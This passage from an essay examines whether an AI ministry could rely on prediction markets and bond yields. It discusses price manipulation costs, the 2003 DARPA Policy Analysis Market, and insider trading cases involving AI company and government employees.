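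Refunds also make conditional contracts easier to manipulate. A chipmaker that opposed restrictions could buy the contract on AI arriving early under restrictions, raising its price until the policy looked useless. If the ministry then dropped the policy, the exchange would refund the chipmaker, which would lose only the interest on its money.

### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 the US defence department abandoned a plan for a market much like this. Its research agency, DARPA, wanted traders in the Policy Analysis Market to bet on political events in the Middle East. DARPA described markets as "extremely efficient, effective and timely aggregators" of scattered information. Hanson, who helped design the project, wanted traders to bet on combinations of events, such as whether Saudi Arabia would remain stable if American troops withdrew.

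The plan became public in July as a scheme for betting on terrorism and assassination. Two senators denounced it, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Birchler and Facchinetti add that a betting market correctly predicted that the official responsible for the plan would resign.

The market planned in 2003 never opened, so it shows only how such a scheme can fail politically. A ministry that offered contracts on deaths caused by AI would provoke the same outrage. Contracts on economic growth or AI capabilities would be easier to defend, since anyone can already bet on similar things. Critics of the 2003 plan also feared that terrorists could profit from their own attacks. Contracts on AI raise a milder form of this concern, because an AI company can influence whether and when the event being bet on happens.

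### What it costs to move a price

AI companies that want to avoid restrictions would have reason to distort a price that the ministry relied on. So would campaigners who want restrictions, foreign governments and anyone who had bet on chip shares. Whether they could afford to do so depends on the market.

Polymarket's AGI contract had $9,139 of liquidity in June, so a trader with $10,000 could probably have bought every contract on offer and pushed the price almost anywhere. Other traders could then have profited by pushing it back, but only if they noticed and thought it worth tying up their money until the end of the year.

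Distorting prices costs more in a busier market. In the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential campaign, one trader on the exchange Intrade placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost around $4 million, according to the economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi. Throughout that period, Romney's chances looked better on Intrade than on a rival exchange. Nobody knows whether the trader wanted to make Romney look stronger or was wrong about his chances.

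The Treasury market is much harder to manipulate. Even the enlarged buybacks of autumn 2026, with a limit of $42 billion over about two months, did not keep long-term yields down, and AI companies' large bond issues were each associated with a rise in yields of only about 4 basis points. Neither was an attempt at manipulation, but they suggest roughly how much money one would take. A rise of 4 basis points would add only 0.4 percentage points to the implied chance of extinction or limitless abundance within ten years. A manipulator could later sell or buy back most of the bonds, so the loss would be much smaller than the sum involved, but few people have tens of billions of dollars to risk.

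A ministry could make its own contracts more expensive to move by subsidising them. Hanson invented an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell, and whose possible loss has a fixed limit. Under his formula, pushing the price from p₀ up to p₁ costs

b × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))

where b depends on the subsidy. If the price starts at 50%, the most the ministry can lose is b × ln 2, so a $10 million subsidy gives a b of about $14.4 million. Doubling the price from 12% to 24% would then cost $2.1 million. If the true probability was 12%, the manipulator should expect to get about $1.45 million of that back and lose the other $660,000.

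That loss would go to whoever corrected the price, so manipulation would attract better-informed traders. Diercks and colleagues cite a 2009 paper in which Hanson and Ryan Oprea show that prediction markets can give reliable forecasts despite manipulators, although laboratory experiments have had mixed results. But if restrictions would reduce Anthropic's trillion-dollar value by 1%, its shareholders would lose more than $10 billion, and $660,000 would be a trivial amount to spend on avoiding them. The subsidy therefore protects the price only if other traders are alert and have enough money to correct it repeatedly.

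### Traders who already know

Employees of AI companies know more about the next model than anyone else, and some people have apparently been betting with that knowledge. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total, according to The Information. OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

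The sums can be much larger. The Department of Justice alleges that Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, used confidential company data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). He allegedly bet that the musician d4vd would be Google's most searched person of the year when the market price implied a chance near zero (Fortune, 2026), and d4vd did come top.

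If the allegations are true, those bets made the price more accurate, and the people on the other side lost money. Exchanges have cited the greater accuracy as a reason to let insiders trade. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi courted people with inside information because their bets serve as a "signal".

A ministry interested only in accuracy might agree, but outsiders who keep losing to insiders will eventually stop trading, leaving the insiders with nobody to bet against. In Birchler and Facchinetti's model, the authority solves this by taking the other side of the trades and treating its losses as the price of the information. An AI ministry that did this would in effect be paying AI companies' employees to leak secrets.

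Levin and colleagues explain that in the United States, trading on private information is not in itself unlawful under the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule. It is generally unlawful if the trader obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An employee usually owes the company such a duty. A company that bet on its own unannounced results might not be breaching one, because it owns the information, but the exchange's rules could still forbid the bet.

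Levin and colleagues distinguish trading on confidential information from trading on an event that one can influence. In July 2026 the CFTC settled a case of the second kind with a former congressman, who had traded a contract on an event the CFTC said he "controlled". He agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading for three years, according to Foley's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026). An executive who could decide whether OpenAI announced AGI would be in a similar position, with more influence over the outcome than any manipulator has over the price.

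Government staff can misuse private knowledge too. A White House teleprompter operator, Gabriel Perez, used advance access to presidential speeches to bet on which words they would contain. He had to repay $107,539 and pay a $65,000 penalty, as Renshaw reported for Reuters. Prosecutors have also charged a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using classified information to bet on a military operation. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026), the CFTC's parallel complaint was its first insider trading case over event contracts.

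Officials at the AI ministry would know about restrictions before anyone else and could profit by trading conditional contracts or chip shares. The ministry would have to ban its staff from trading and limit who knew about a coming decision. To learn what AI companies' employees know, it could require the companies to report their test results confidentially instead of relying on market prices. Officials would then get the same facts without employees having to place bets or break their employment contracts.
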